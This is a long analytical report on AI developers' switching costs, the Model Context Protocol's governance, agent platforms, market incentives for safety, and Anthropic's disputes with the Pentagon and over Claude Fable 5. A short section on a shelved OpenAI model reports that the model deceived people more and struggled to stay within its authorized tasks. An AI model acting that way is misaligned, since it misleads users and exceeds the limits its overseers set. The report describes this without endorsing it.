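Anthropic relies on other companies for computers and much of its distribution, but it builds its own developer tools, as do OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A programmer who has used Claude Code or Codex for a year has written instructions for it, connected it to other software and learned where it fails. If that work is hard to transfer to another tool, the maker could keep customers after rival models catch up.

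### What customers would leave behind

Developers can easily move written instructions from one coding agent to another. A coding agent reads a file that explains how a project works, including how to run its tests. In August 2025, OpenAI released a common format for this file, called AGENTS.md. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), an industry group that now maintains the format, reported in December that more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it, along with competing tools such as Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The group's examples did not include Claude Code, but a developer can copy the instructions into another file in minutes.

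The harness, the code that gives a model instructions and controls which tools it can use, is harder to replace. Engineers adjust it to suit a particular model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the past year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working AI system while keeping the software around it. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. For 45%, performance dropped enough that they had to rework the software or went back to the old model.

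These figures probably overstate how hard it is to leave a supplier. Some companies may have been moving to a newer model from the same developer, which also takes work. The customer may also own the harness. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that the harness now affects results more than the choice among frontier models. Box tests different combinations of the two, so it can keep a harness that works and change the model inside it.

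When switching AI suppliers takes a few weeks of engineering, small customers are more likely to stay than large ones. Suppose the switch takes two engineers four weeks and costs $40,000, and the new supplier is 20% cheaper. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI recovers the cost in under three months, while one that spends $50,000 needs four years. Among Ramp's businesses, a few heavy spenders provide most of the revenue, so the customers who matter most have the strongest reason to switch. However, large companies often have many systems to convert, which raises their switching costs.

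### How the Model Context Protocol works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Anthropic developed it for its own teams and released it in November 2024 for anyone to use. Connecting five AI applications to 100 business tools could take 500 separate connectors, but with a shared protocol each application and tool only has to support the protocol once, for a total of 105 implementations.

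Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which invoices are overdue. The accounting company runs a program called an MCP server, and the assistant contains a client that connects to it. The client requests a list of the server's tools, which describes each tool and the inputs it needs. The assistant passes this list to the model, which writes a request to use the search tool with the word "overdue". If the assistant allows the request, the client sends it to the server, which runs the search and returns the results. The model then uses them to write an answer.

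Every request from the model to the accounting software goes through the assistant, called the host in the Model Context Protocol specification. Whoever makes the host therefore decides what the model may do.

OpenAI adopted Anthropic's MCP in March 2025, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) described Anthropic as OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. OpenAI first added support to its toolkit for building agents, then to ChatGPT over the following months. Google announced support in May. Hugging Face's *MCP is at a Tipping Point* notes that OpenAI could have built a competing standard instead. By December, there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers. By July 2026, the main MCP software packages had over 400 million downloads a month, although this overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same package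 repeatedly.

OpenAI could adopt MCP without buying anything from Anthropic, and doing so gave it access to connectors that other companies had already written. This helps explain why the protocol spread among competitors. Now that they use it, MCP's popularity no longer depends on Claude being the best model.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block as part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The foundation's board decides how to spend money and which projects to accept. Its members include people from OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (Agentic AI Foundation, *Governing Board*). But the board does not control the protocol's design. Anthropic said in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that the project's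 governance would stay the same.

Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, core maintainers vote on changes, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision. Both work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra, who helped invent the protocol, held the position before the donation, and Den Delimarsky joined him in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The other core maintainers include employees of Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and a third person from Anthropic.

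Rivals also can't remove the veto by vote alone, because only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance structure. Any such change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project.

This gives Anthropic's employees a lot of power over the official text, but less over what companies do with it. The positions belong to individuals, so a lead maintainer who took a job at OpenAI would keep the veto. Anyone may also copy the specification and publish a different version. A split would make MCP less useful, because it works best when everyone follows the same rules, but the possibility limits how lead maintainers can use their power. Anthropic's employees can block a change on their own, but a new requirement takes effect in practice only if other companies build it into their products.

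Anthropic kept control of the products it built around the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a directory of more than 950 connectors, up from about 75 in December 2025. Companies with a connector in the directory get a dashboard showing how people use it in Claude. Claude can also reach MCP servers inside a customer's private network. These features make Claude more convenient, but a competitor can build its own directory and connect to the same servers.

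### A standard that helps customers leave

Companies that adopt the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also adopt much of Anthropic's original design. MCP's maintainers prefer to have one way of solving each problem, so adopters have less room to substitute their own methods. In that sense, Anthropic has influenced how its competitors build products.

The same openness makes Anthropic easier to replace. A business that writes an MCP server so that Claude can read its customer database can connect ChatGPT to the same server. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer that publishes tools its rivals can use must give customers another reason to stay. MCP became an industry standard because it works with every supplier, so Anthropic could not make it exclusive without destroying much of its value.

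Anthropic may still have gained more than it lost by opening its protocol. ChatGPT had far more users in late 2024, so if every AI developer had kept its own protocol, software companies would probably have written connectors for ChatGPT first. With a shared protocol, connectors written for ChatGPT's users can also work with Claude. Opening a standard therefore helps a smaller company avoid exclusion, though it does little to lock in customers.

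MCP might also lose importance. Coding agents can run many programs by typing text commands, without an MCP server. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), the maintainers discussed whether such agents had made the protocol less relevant.

### Where more of the customer's work stays with the supplier

Since July 2026, MCP has kept no information between requests. Each request contains what the server needs to process it, so a customer who stops using the protocol loses no stored data. Coding tools and agent platforms can store much more. An agent platform controls which AI agents run, what they may access and what happens when they fail. It may store their permissions, their memory of past work and the state of unfinished tasks, all of which a customer would have to rebuild after switching to another platform.

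A company can use a platform without depending on it, so VentureBeat asked businesses which platform was their main one. In the August 2026 survey that Marshall reports, 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's platform called it their main one (69%), compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's (38%). No platform with at least 25 users had a lower rate. This suggests that many companies had installed Anthropic's platform without moving their most important work to it.

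Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the sample has other problems. VentureBeat's 169 qualifying respondents chose to take part, and a disproportionate share came from medium-sized companies outside the technology industry. A company can name only one main platform, so Anthropic's rate would also be lower if its users tended to run more platforms than OpenAI's did.

The results also change too quickly to show a trend. Microsoft was the most commonly named main platform in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes an earlier wave of 107 companies, 70% of which used Microsoft's platform. In August, only 31 of 168 (18%) did. Businesses can't have abandoned Microsoft that fast, so most of the difference must come from who answered or how VentureBeat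 asked.

Anthropic was closer to OpenAI when the August survey asked about the next 12 months. Thirty-six companies were considering Anthropic's platform and 41 were considering OpenAI's, while 45 already used Anthropic's and 75 used OpenAI's. These answers are only a loose guide to future sales because the question combined adopting, adding and replacing platforms.

Many buyers are trying not to depend on any one platform. In the earlier survey wave, the median company used three, and two-thirds planned to change platforms within a year, even though they rated their current ones 4.17 out of 5. About 11% expected to control their agents mainly through an outside platform independent of model developers by the end of 2026, and another 13% through software they built themselves. More than half expected a mixture. Only about one in ten said close fit with a leading model was an important reason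 for choosing a platform. A developer's platform could therefore keep its customers after the developer lost its capability lead, but a company that makes no models could own such a platform just as well.

The platform owner and the model developer can be different companies. For example, Microsoft (2026) announced in July that its agent service can use Anthropic's Claude. If a customer stores its agents' permissions and records in that service, Microsoft keeps the customer even if the customer replaces Claude with another model.

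### Can a protocol or platform carry a safety rule?

MCP already includes some security rules about identity. Its July 2026 version requires an application to check which login service issued an authorization before using it, if the service supplies that information. It also bans applications from reusing one login service's credentials with another, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). These rules make it harder for an attacker to trick an application into sending a login code to the wrong place. They apply to any product that follows the new version, including those made by Anthropic's competitors.

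Delimarsky has led much of the protocol's security work, and the ban on reusing credentials probably comes from a group of proposals he worked on. The ban is a plausible example of an Anthropic employee shaping a security rule for the whole industry. But it protects every company's customers and takes little effort to follow, so rivals had their own reasons to accept it. Delimarsky worked at Microsoft before joining Anthropic, and he might have promoted similar rules from there.

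Permissions are harder to enforce through MCP, because a protocol works best for rules that the company at the other end can check. The specification requires hosts to get a user's explicit consent before using any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. An accounting server, for example, can reject a request that lacks valid credentials, but it can't check whether the assistant asked the user first.

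The maintainers are moving logging out of MCP. In the July version, they began phasing out a feature that servers used to send log messages to applications, and they recommend general-purpose logging software instead. Businesses can still record what their agents do, but MCP won't set a common rule for those records.

An agent platform can enforce permissions more directly because requests pass through it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies software that sits between agents and their tools. This gateway must block a request if any check fails, and it can require approval before a tool runs. It could apply the same limits to Claude and to a rival's model. Anthropic can set similar limits on its own platform, but they would apply to competitors' models only if customers also ran those models there.

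Customers generally want this kind of control. In Plumb's survey, 37% named limited security and permission features as their biggest concern when choosing a platform, and 21% of companies could not stop an agent's runaway spending as it happened. A platform owner needs little market power to spread rules its customers want, but it would need much more to impose a rule that made agents less useful, such as a ban on certain research.

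No company seems to have used MCP or an agent platform to make rivals follow a rule about catastrophic risk. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, worked with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers on security guidance for the protocol, but CoSAI (2026) explicitly excludes general questions of model safety and alignment.

In principle, a company that makes DNA to order could accept requests only from AI applications whose models had passed an independent biological safety test. To support this rule, MCP would need a reliable way to prove which model was behind each request. At present it only recommends that an application give its own name. Anthropic's employees could propose the change, but it would have little effect until competitors supported it and DNA companies required it.

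## Does a reputation for safety win or lose customers?

Businesses want control over what their own AI agents can do, and some choose a platform for its security features. They have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers. People call both safety, so a developer known for safety may gain customers because it offers control and security, and lose customers because of its safeguards for strangers.

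Some safety features protect the buyer. A bank wants its AI supplier to keep customer records private, an airline wants a chatbot that doesn't invent refund rules, and both want the service to work every day. Other features protect the public from rare disasters, for instance by stopping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Buyers share the drawbacks of these features, such as refused requests, extra monitoring or later releases, but almost all the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

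### How competition pays for some kinds of safety

Companies that use AI have commercial reasons to make it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how strong those reasons are, using a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing client firms. The clients might be travel agencies that all build chatbots on the same AI model. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money or reputation.

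Everyone tries to maximize profit, and the decisions come in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

A client's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

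Here n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on and k is the amount the client adds. The provider's data is less suited to the client's work, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well it transfers. Accidents cost the client more when b is high, and they become rarer faster as the data grows when β is high. The term a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

Tsoy works backward from the last decision. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit, and the excess grows as they become more numerous or more alike. With five moderately similar agencies and β equal to 1, each reaches a safety level about 1.5 times the most profitable level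 for the industry. This is still about 3% below the best level when travelers' gains from cheaper services are also counted.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it earns money from safety only through its fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with its clients. Suppose better safety training is worth $1 million to each of ten clients, and the provider can capture half of that. It would then earn $5 million and turn down training that cost $6 million, even though the training would be worth $10 million to its clients. The clients would all be better off if they paid the provider more to do it, but each bargains separately and nobody arranges the deal.

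When clients do some of the safety training themselves and ρ is 0.5, a provider that captures half the gain uses only a quarter as much safety data as would maximize everyone's combined profit. The clients make up the difference, so their chatbots end up equally safe at a higher cost. When the provider does all the safety training, its underinvestment makes the chatbots less safe. But fierce competition makes clients willing to pay more for safety, which can cancel out the provider's weaker incentive, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

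When rival AI models catch up, clients can threaten to leave, so the provider will probably keep less of the gain. In the example with ρ at 0.5, reducing the provider's share from half to a quarter would cut its safety data by another three-quarters. A developer that lost its capability lead might therefore have less commercial reason to invest even in the safety its customers want. But rival providers might also compete on safety, as the travel agencies do. Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

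Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The analysis covers errors common enough for more data to reduce them steadily, and b includes only losses the client bears. Suppose a safeguard costs a client $100,000 a year and prevents an average of $10 million a year in harm to the public, of which the client would have suffered $1,000. The client would pay up to $99,000 a year to avoid the safeguard. If a rival offered an equally good model without it, competition would work against safety.

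The reasons businesses give for their choices mostly concern their own protection and costs. The security features companies look for in an agent platform protect their own systems, and the software companies that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026 mostly wanted to save money. According to 凤凰网, businesses were also finding that many of their tasks didn't need the most advanced model. This evidence doesn't show how buyers react when a developer insists on protecting the public in ways that disadvantage them. Two disputes in 2026, one with the Pentagon and one over Claude Fable 5, give some evidence of that.

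### The Pentagon dispute

Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first developer to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Department of War wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Common Dreams reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this a commonsense request and said no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it did not want to take part in such decisions and was concerned only about the two excluded uses.

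The Pentagon was making the same demand of three of Anthropic's rivals. An official claimed that one had agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The claim came from one side during a negotiation and doesn't establish what each rival finally signed, but it suggests that Anthropic was largely alone in refusing.

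Anthropic held its position past the February 27 deadline. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from its own contracts and from its contractors' work on them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that OpenAI took over a deal worth up to $200 million.

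#### Consumers and businesses react

The public responded immediately. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that nearly four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app on February 28 as on the day before, while US downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that day, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose by about a quarter on each of the first two days, so some of the new users were paying.

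These percentages exaggerate the harm to OpenAI. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% that Saturday but a few days later were only 2% below the previous week's level. Its worldwide use was rising again on Monday. Claude had also been climbing in the App Store before the refusal. It ranked 124th on January 28 and had risen most of the way to first place by February 22.

ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If 1% of them had switched, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%. A public stand on safety can therefore bring a smaller company many new users without putting much pressure on a larger rival. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear, and Sensor Tower's figures cover only the first few days.

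Businesses didn't abandon Anthropic either. Its annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed a confidential draft of its prospectus, according to Particle News. Even if spent in full within one year, the lost Pentagon deal would have equaled only 1.4% of the February figure. The growth shows that the designation didn't stop Anthropic from selling, but it is poor evidence that the refusal attracted business customers, because demand for the company's coding tools was already rising quickly.

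Anthropic still treats the conflict as a commercial danger. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company told investors it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company expects some customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to avoid lawsuits, so these warnings do not show that customers have left. Such losses are plausible, though, because a company that sells to the military might avoid Claude even if it has no objection to Anthropic's rules.

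#### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August, a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. *Open Magazine*'s *The Claude War* treated the decision as a victory over the Pentagon, but the ruling did not settle the other case.

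On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on Claude's behavior as well as the contract. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation that was already under way. The majority concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed. They rejected the free-speech claim because they found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

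The ruling treats a safeguard as a reliability problem. Anthropic wanted to protect the public from certain uses of Claude, but the military considered a model that might refuse an order defective. On this reasoning, any developer that trains its models to refuse some government requests could also be designated a supply-chain risk. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it widens the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors less certain of their own position.

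On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it would let the Pentagon punish American companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of November 20, the court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

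#### Did the refusal change government practice?

The Pentagon kept its demand to use AI for "all lawful purposes" and changed suppliers. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that, by September 10, it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier.

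The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that high switching costs don't guarantee influence over a customer that is determined to leave and has adequate alternatives. Michael said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and contractors had built Claude deep into military systems. Yet the Pentagon was ready to leave almost completely in a little over six months. The government is an unusual buyer, because it cares less about price than most companies do, can order its contractors to switch, and objected to the principle of a supplier setting limits. An ordinary business equally dependent on Claude might have accepted a rule it disliked.

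It is uncertain how adequate they were. Michael said that people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he was defending his own department's decision. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as a way to build agents, more than the models themselves.

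The dispute changed how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael called the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier a mistake and said its main aim was now to have several models. Future developers are therefore less likely to have enough power over the Pentagon to impose a limit. The refusal may have weakened the next company that refuses, unless a final court ruling bars the government from punishing a supplier for refusing.

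Anthropic did gain sympathy elsewhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it, as did groups of former judges, retired officers and industry associations. This support might help with hiring or lobbying, but it did not persuade the Pentagon.

### Fable 5: one safeguard, two meanings

Anthropic imposed safety terms on ordinary businesses with Claude Fable 5, including a rule about keeping data for 30 days to catch misuse. The rule shows how protecting the public can conflict with protecting the buyer. Retool promises in nearly all its contracts to delete its customers' data. Its founder, David Hsu, told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not keep that promise if it used Fable, "so we just don't use it", in 凤凰网's Chinese version of the interview. Hsu turned Fable down because the rule would have made Retool less trustworthy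 to its own customers, not because he objected to safety.

Anthropic later tried to solve the problem by letting some customers control the stored data. Mowshowitz notes that the company also discussed the issue in its prospectus, which suggests that the objections went beyond Retool. Other users disliked the limits on what Fable would do.

It is much harder to tell how many customers these rules drove away. Anthropic's share of spending on OpenRouter fell sharply between January and September, but Fable came out only in June, and OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models in July. Even Retool moved partly to save money. The hidden restriction on building language models applied to so few requests that it probably did Anthropic more harm by reducing customers' trust than by denying them usable answers, since they could not tell whether they were getting the full model.

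The evidence suggests that the data rule lost Anthropic some business from companies that handle sensitive information, and that cheaper competitors made it easier for them to leave. Some customers accepted the terms when they needed the model's capabilities. One was ReadyM, a video game start-up that still preferred Fable 5.1.

#### When the government switches off the product

Fable 5 also became a reliability problem for its customers. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, barring access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to a company statement that Stratechery reprints. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, already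 known flaws that other public models could also find. The government later lifted the restrictions.

A customer that had built its work around Fable lost access through no fault of its own, and Anthropic warned investors that this could happen again. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected foreign customers to gradually switch to domestic suppliers, although only China had good ones. The analyst also thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model, and argued that Anthropic hurt itself most by fighting the government.

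Anthropic's reputation may have contributed to the order. In April, the company had announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so skilled at cyberattacks. A developer that warns officials about its own models gives them a reason to intervene when a safeguard appears to fail. Intervention may make the public safer if the warnings are right, but buyers have to plan for sudden interruptions that they might not face with a supplier that attracts less attention.

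#### What stricter enforcement would cost

Anthropic's prospectus also gives a rough idea of the sales a developer risks by enforcing its own rules. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Its revenue in that period was $33.1 billion, so those customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least eight times the value of the Pentagon deal. Some experts think much of the money came from companies using Claude's answers to train competing models.

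Not all of these violations threaten public safety, and Anthropic would save some computing costs by refusing these customers. But the more misuse a developer catches, the more paying users it loses. Its law-abiding customers usually won't notice the better detection, let alone pay more for it.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

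The delay probably did little harm to OpenAI's business. OpenAI still had an earlier Astra model to sell, and in Ramp's October data, spending on its tokens grew faster than spending on those of Anthropic, its main competitor. OpenAI might have grown even faster with the new model.

Suppose a developer sells $4 billion of AI services a month and a better model would have raised sales by 5%. Delaying that model by six weeks would cost about $300 million. The cost would be higher if a rival had a much better model and customers were signing long contracts, because the developer would never recover some of the lost sales. Caution is therefore less expensive for a developer close to the frontier than for one that has fallen behind. A strong current model supports safety in this way, even if it isn't the best available.

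This case is limited evidence of whether companies will accept a commercial loss to protect the public, because a model that deceives its users or takes unauthorized actions is also a bad product. A business would not want it deleting files or hiding mistakes, so OpenAI was protecting its customers as well as everyone else. Withholding a model that customers would have loved and that endangered only outsiders would have been a stronger test.

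### Are safety claims a sales pitch?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, sympathizes with people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, then released a version with safeguards two months later. Such a warning also advertises how powerful the product is. But Thompson accepts that the company is sincere. He found Fable far more impressive than other models and considered the cautious release justified. He argues that this sincerity gives Anthropic license to favor its business aggressively and even to challenge the government.

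A developer's safety rules can also benefit it commercially. Keeping customers' data for 30 days can help catch misuse, but data about how people use a model is also commercially valuable. A restriction on building frontier language models may slow dangerous research, but it also hinders competitors.

The Pentagon dispute supports Amodei's reply that Anthropic has made safety choices that cost it money, because the company couldn't have counted on a surge of downloads when it accepted the risk of a government blacklist. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, playing them down to investors would be odd, though a pitch meant for customers and officials may not suit investors.

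Neither side can settle the matter by citing policies that serve both safety and profit. Cases where the two conflict are more informative. Anthropic softened Fable's hidden restriction and its data rule after users objected, but it did not give way to the Pentagon. It may regard surveillance and autonomous weapons as more serious than the details of data storage, or losing the Pentagon may have cost it little compared with losing business customers. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Fried reports, or an average of $1.7 billion each. A refusal that angered one of them would test its commitment more than losing a $200 million deal.

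### Which kind of trust lasts?

Buyers can still trust a developer to protect them after it loses its capability lead. A bank choosing among five equally good models still needs privacy and dependable service, and it may care about them even more because the models differ in little else. A rival needs only a day to copy a promise to delete data, but years to build a record of keeping it. That record belongs to the developer rather than its cloud suppliers, but a leak or a sudden change in terms can quickly damage it. Fable's data rule, which was justified on public safety grounds, did some of that damage.

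The commercial case for being trusted to protect the public is weaker. That trust brought Claude many new users in a few days and won Anthropic allies among its rivals' employees, but there is no good evidence that businesses will pay more for it year after year. It also carries political risk because officials who want fewer limits may punish the developer, and officials who fear its models may shut them off.

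Governments could narrow the gap between the two by making companies pay for the harm their AI does to others. In Tsoy's analysis, fines for accidents raise b, so clients and the provider invest more in safety, although strict penalties also reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Fines work less well for the largest risks, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and so has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

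A safety-focused developer has its best commercial opportunity in work that protects buyers and the public from the same danger. Businesses want AI agents that are honest, stay within their permissions and stop when told to. Work on these problems might also help prevent a catastrophe, and a developer can sell it without persuading customers to pay for strangers' safety. The developer can't rely on this demand to fund biological safeguards, misuse monitoring or limits on military use, because businesses would often prefer to do without them.

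## How have dominant software platforms made other companies follow their rules?

Businesses rarely pay for safeguards that protect strangers, so a developer that wants such safeguards to spread may have to impose them. Large technology and payment companies have imposed rules on firms they don't own or hire. Browser makers pushed most websites to encrypt their traffic, Apple made apps ask before tracking people, and Visa made shops protect card data.

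A company can enforce its rules on others when it controls something they need, can see whether they comply, and can afford to cut off their access. Suppose following a rule would cost an app maker $1 million a year, and losing a phone's users would cost it $20 million. Complying is cheaper if the app maker has more than a 5% chance of being caught and removed for breaking the rule. But if removing the app would cost the phone maker $30 million in lost phone sales, the app maker may doubt that the phone maker would do it.

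### Browsers and the encrypted web

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a visitor and a website, so no one on the network can read or change what passes between them. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser that used HTTPS rose from 30% to 45% in 2015 to 95% to 99% by about 2020.

Chrome can detect whether each connection is encrypted, and it marks unencrypted sites "Not secure" in the address bar. The label doesn't block a site, but it gives the owner a reason to add encryption before visitors leave. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt also contributed to the spread of encryption. From late 2015, it gave away the certificates that websites need for HTTPS, which removed much of the cost of complying.

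Progress stalled after 2020, partly because users could not see many of the remaining unencrypted connections. Some sites load an unencrypted address and immediately redirect to an encrypted one, so the warning never appears. Thompson and colleagues write that many of the companies responsible could switch without much difficulty but had never paid attention to the problem.

Google responded with a stronger warning that asks users for permission before Chrome opens an unencrypted public site. It made the warning optional in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would turn it on by default in October 2026. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. In 2015, when most visits were unencrypted, the same warning would have interrupted people constantly, and they might have switched to another browser. As more websites adopted encryption, Google could enforce its rule with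 less risk of losing users.

Browser makers have greater power over certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a website's identity. Each browser relies on a list of authorities it trusts. If an authority isn't on the list, visitors to its customers' websites see an error instead of the page, so almost no website owner would buy from an authority that the major browsers reject.

Symantec, which also owned the VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust brands, lost Chrome's trust after outside experts found many problems with its certificates. The Chrome team settled on a plan in July 2017, described in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome first rejected Symantec certificates issued after December 1, 2017, then those issued before June 2016, which the team considered the riskiest. By September 2017, Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor,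 DigiCert, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017).

In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates that first appeared in public logs after November 11 of that year but continue to accept older ones. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome team wrote that Entrust's latest promises resembled earlier ones that had not produced the required improvements. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, set its own cutoff date (PPC Land, 2024). Entrust had little room to resist. Writing for the company in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) called the decision disappointing but added, "We understand what led us here."

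Google could enforce its rules on Symantec and Entrust because Chrome had so many users that no website could risk losing them. It did not need to sell better certificates than those companies. But a browser that blocks sites its competitors open gives users a reason to switch. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the Symantec decision as a consensus among browser makers. When they act together, users who switch see the same error, which reduced each browser maker's risk of losing users by enforcing the rules.

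The penalties fell partly on companies that had done nothing wrong. Websites with Symantec certificates had to replace them or stop working in the major browsers, as Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned. The Entrust plan was gentler on customers, who could keep their existing certificates until they expired.

The encryption rule clearly served the public, since it protects people whichever browser they use. It probably served Google too, because it took data away from other companies without taking much from Google. Internet providers can watch almost everything people do on unencrypted sites, but encryption stops most of that, while Google can still follow people on its own services, such as search and YouTube.

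### Apple's tracking prompt

Every iPhone has a code, the Identifier for Advertisers, that apps can use to recognize the same device across different companies' products. On April 26, 2021, Apple began withholding the code from other companies' apps unless the user agreed in a pop-up. It called the policy App Tracking Transparency (ATT). Apple's software both shows the pop-up and releases the code, so an app can't get the code without asking the user.

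Most people refused. By March 2022, only 17% of users had agreed, according to a figure cited in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023). PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising business, reports an average of 38% for early 2026 from the measurement firm Adjust. The two figures may cover different kinds of apps and users, so they don't establish that people have become more willing to agree.

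Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, forecast in February 2022 that Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) would cost it about $10 billion that year. That was almost 9% of its 2021 advertising revenue, according to *Meta's brutal earnings report helps explain its metaverse shift* (Carpenter, 2022). *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that click rates on the Meta ads most affected by ATT fell by 37%. It also found that online shops that had depended heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to shops that hadn't, depending on the method used to estimate the loss.

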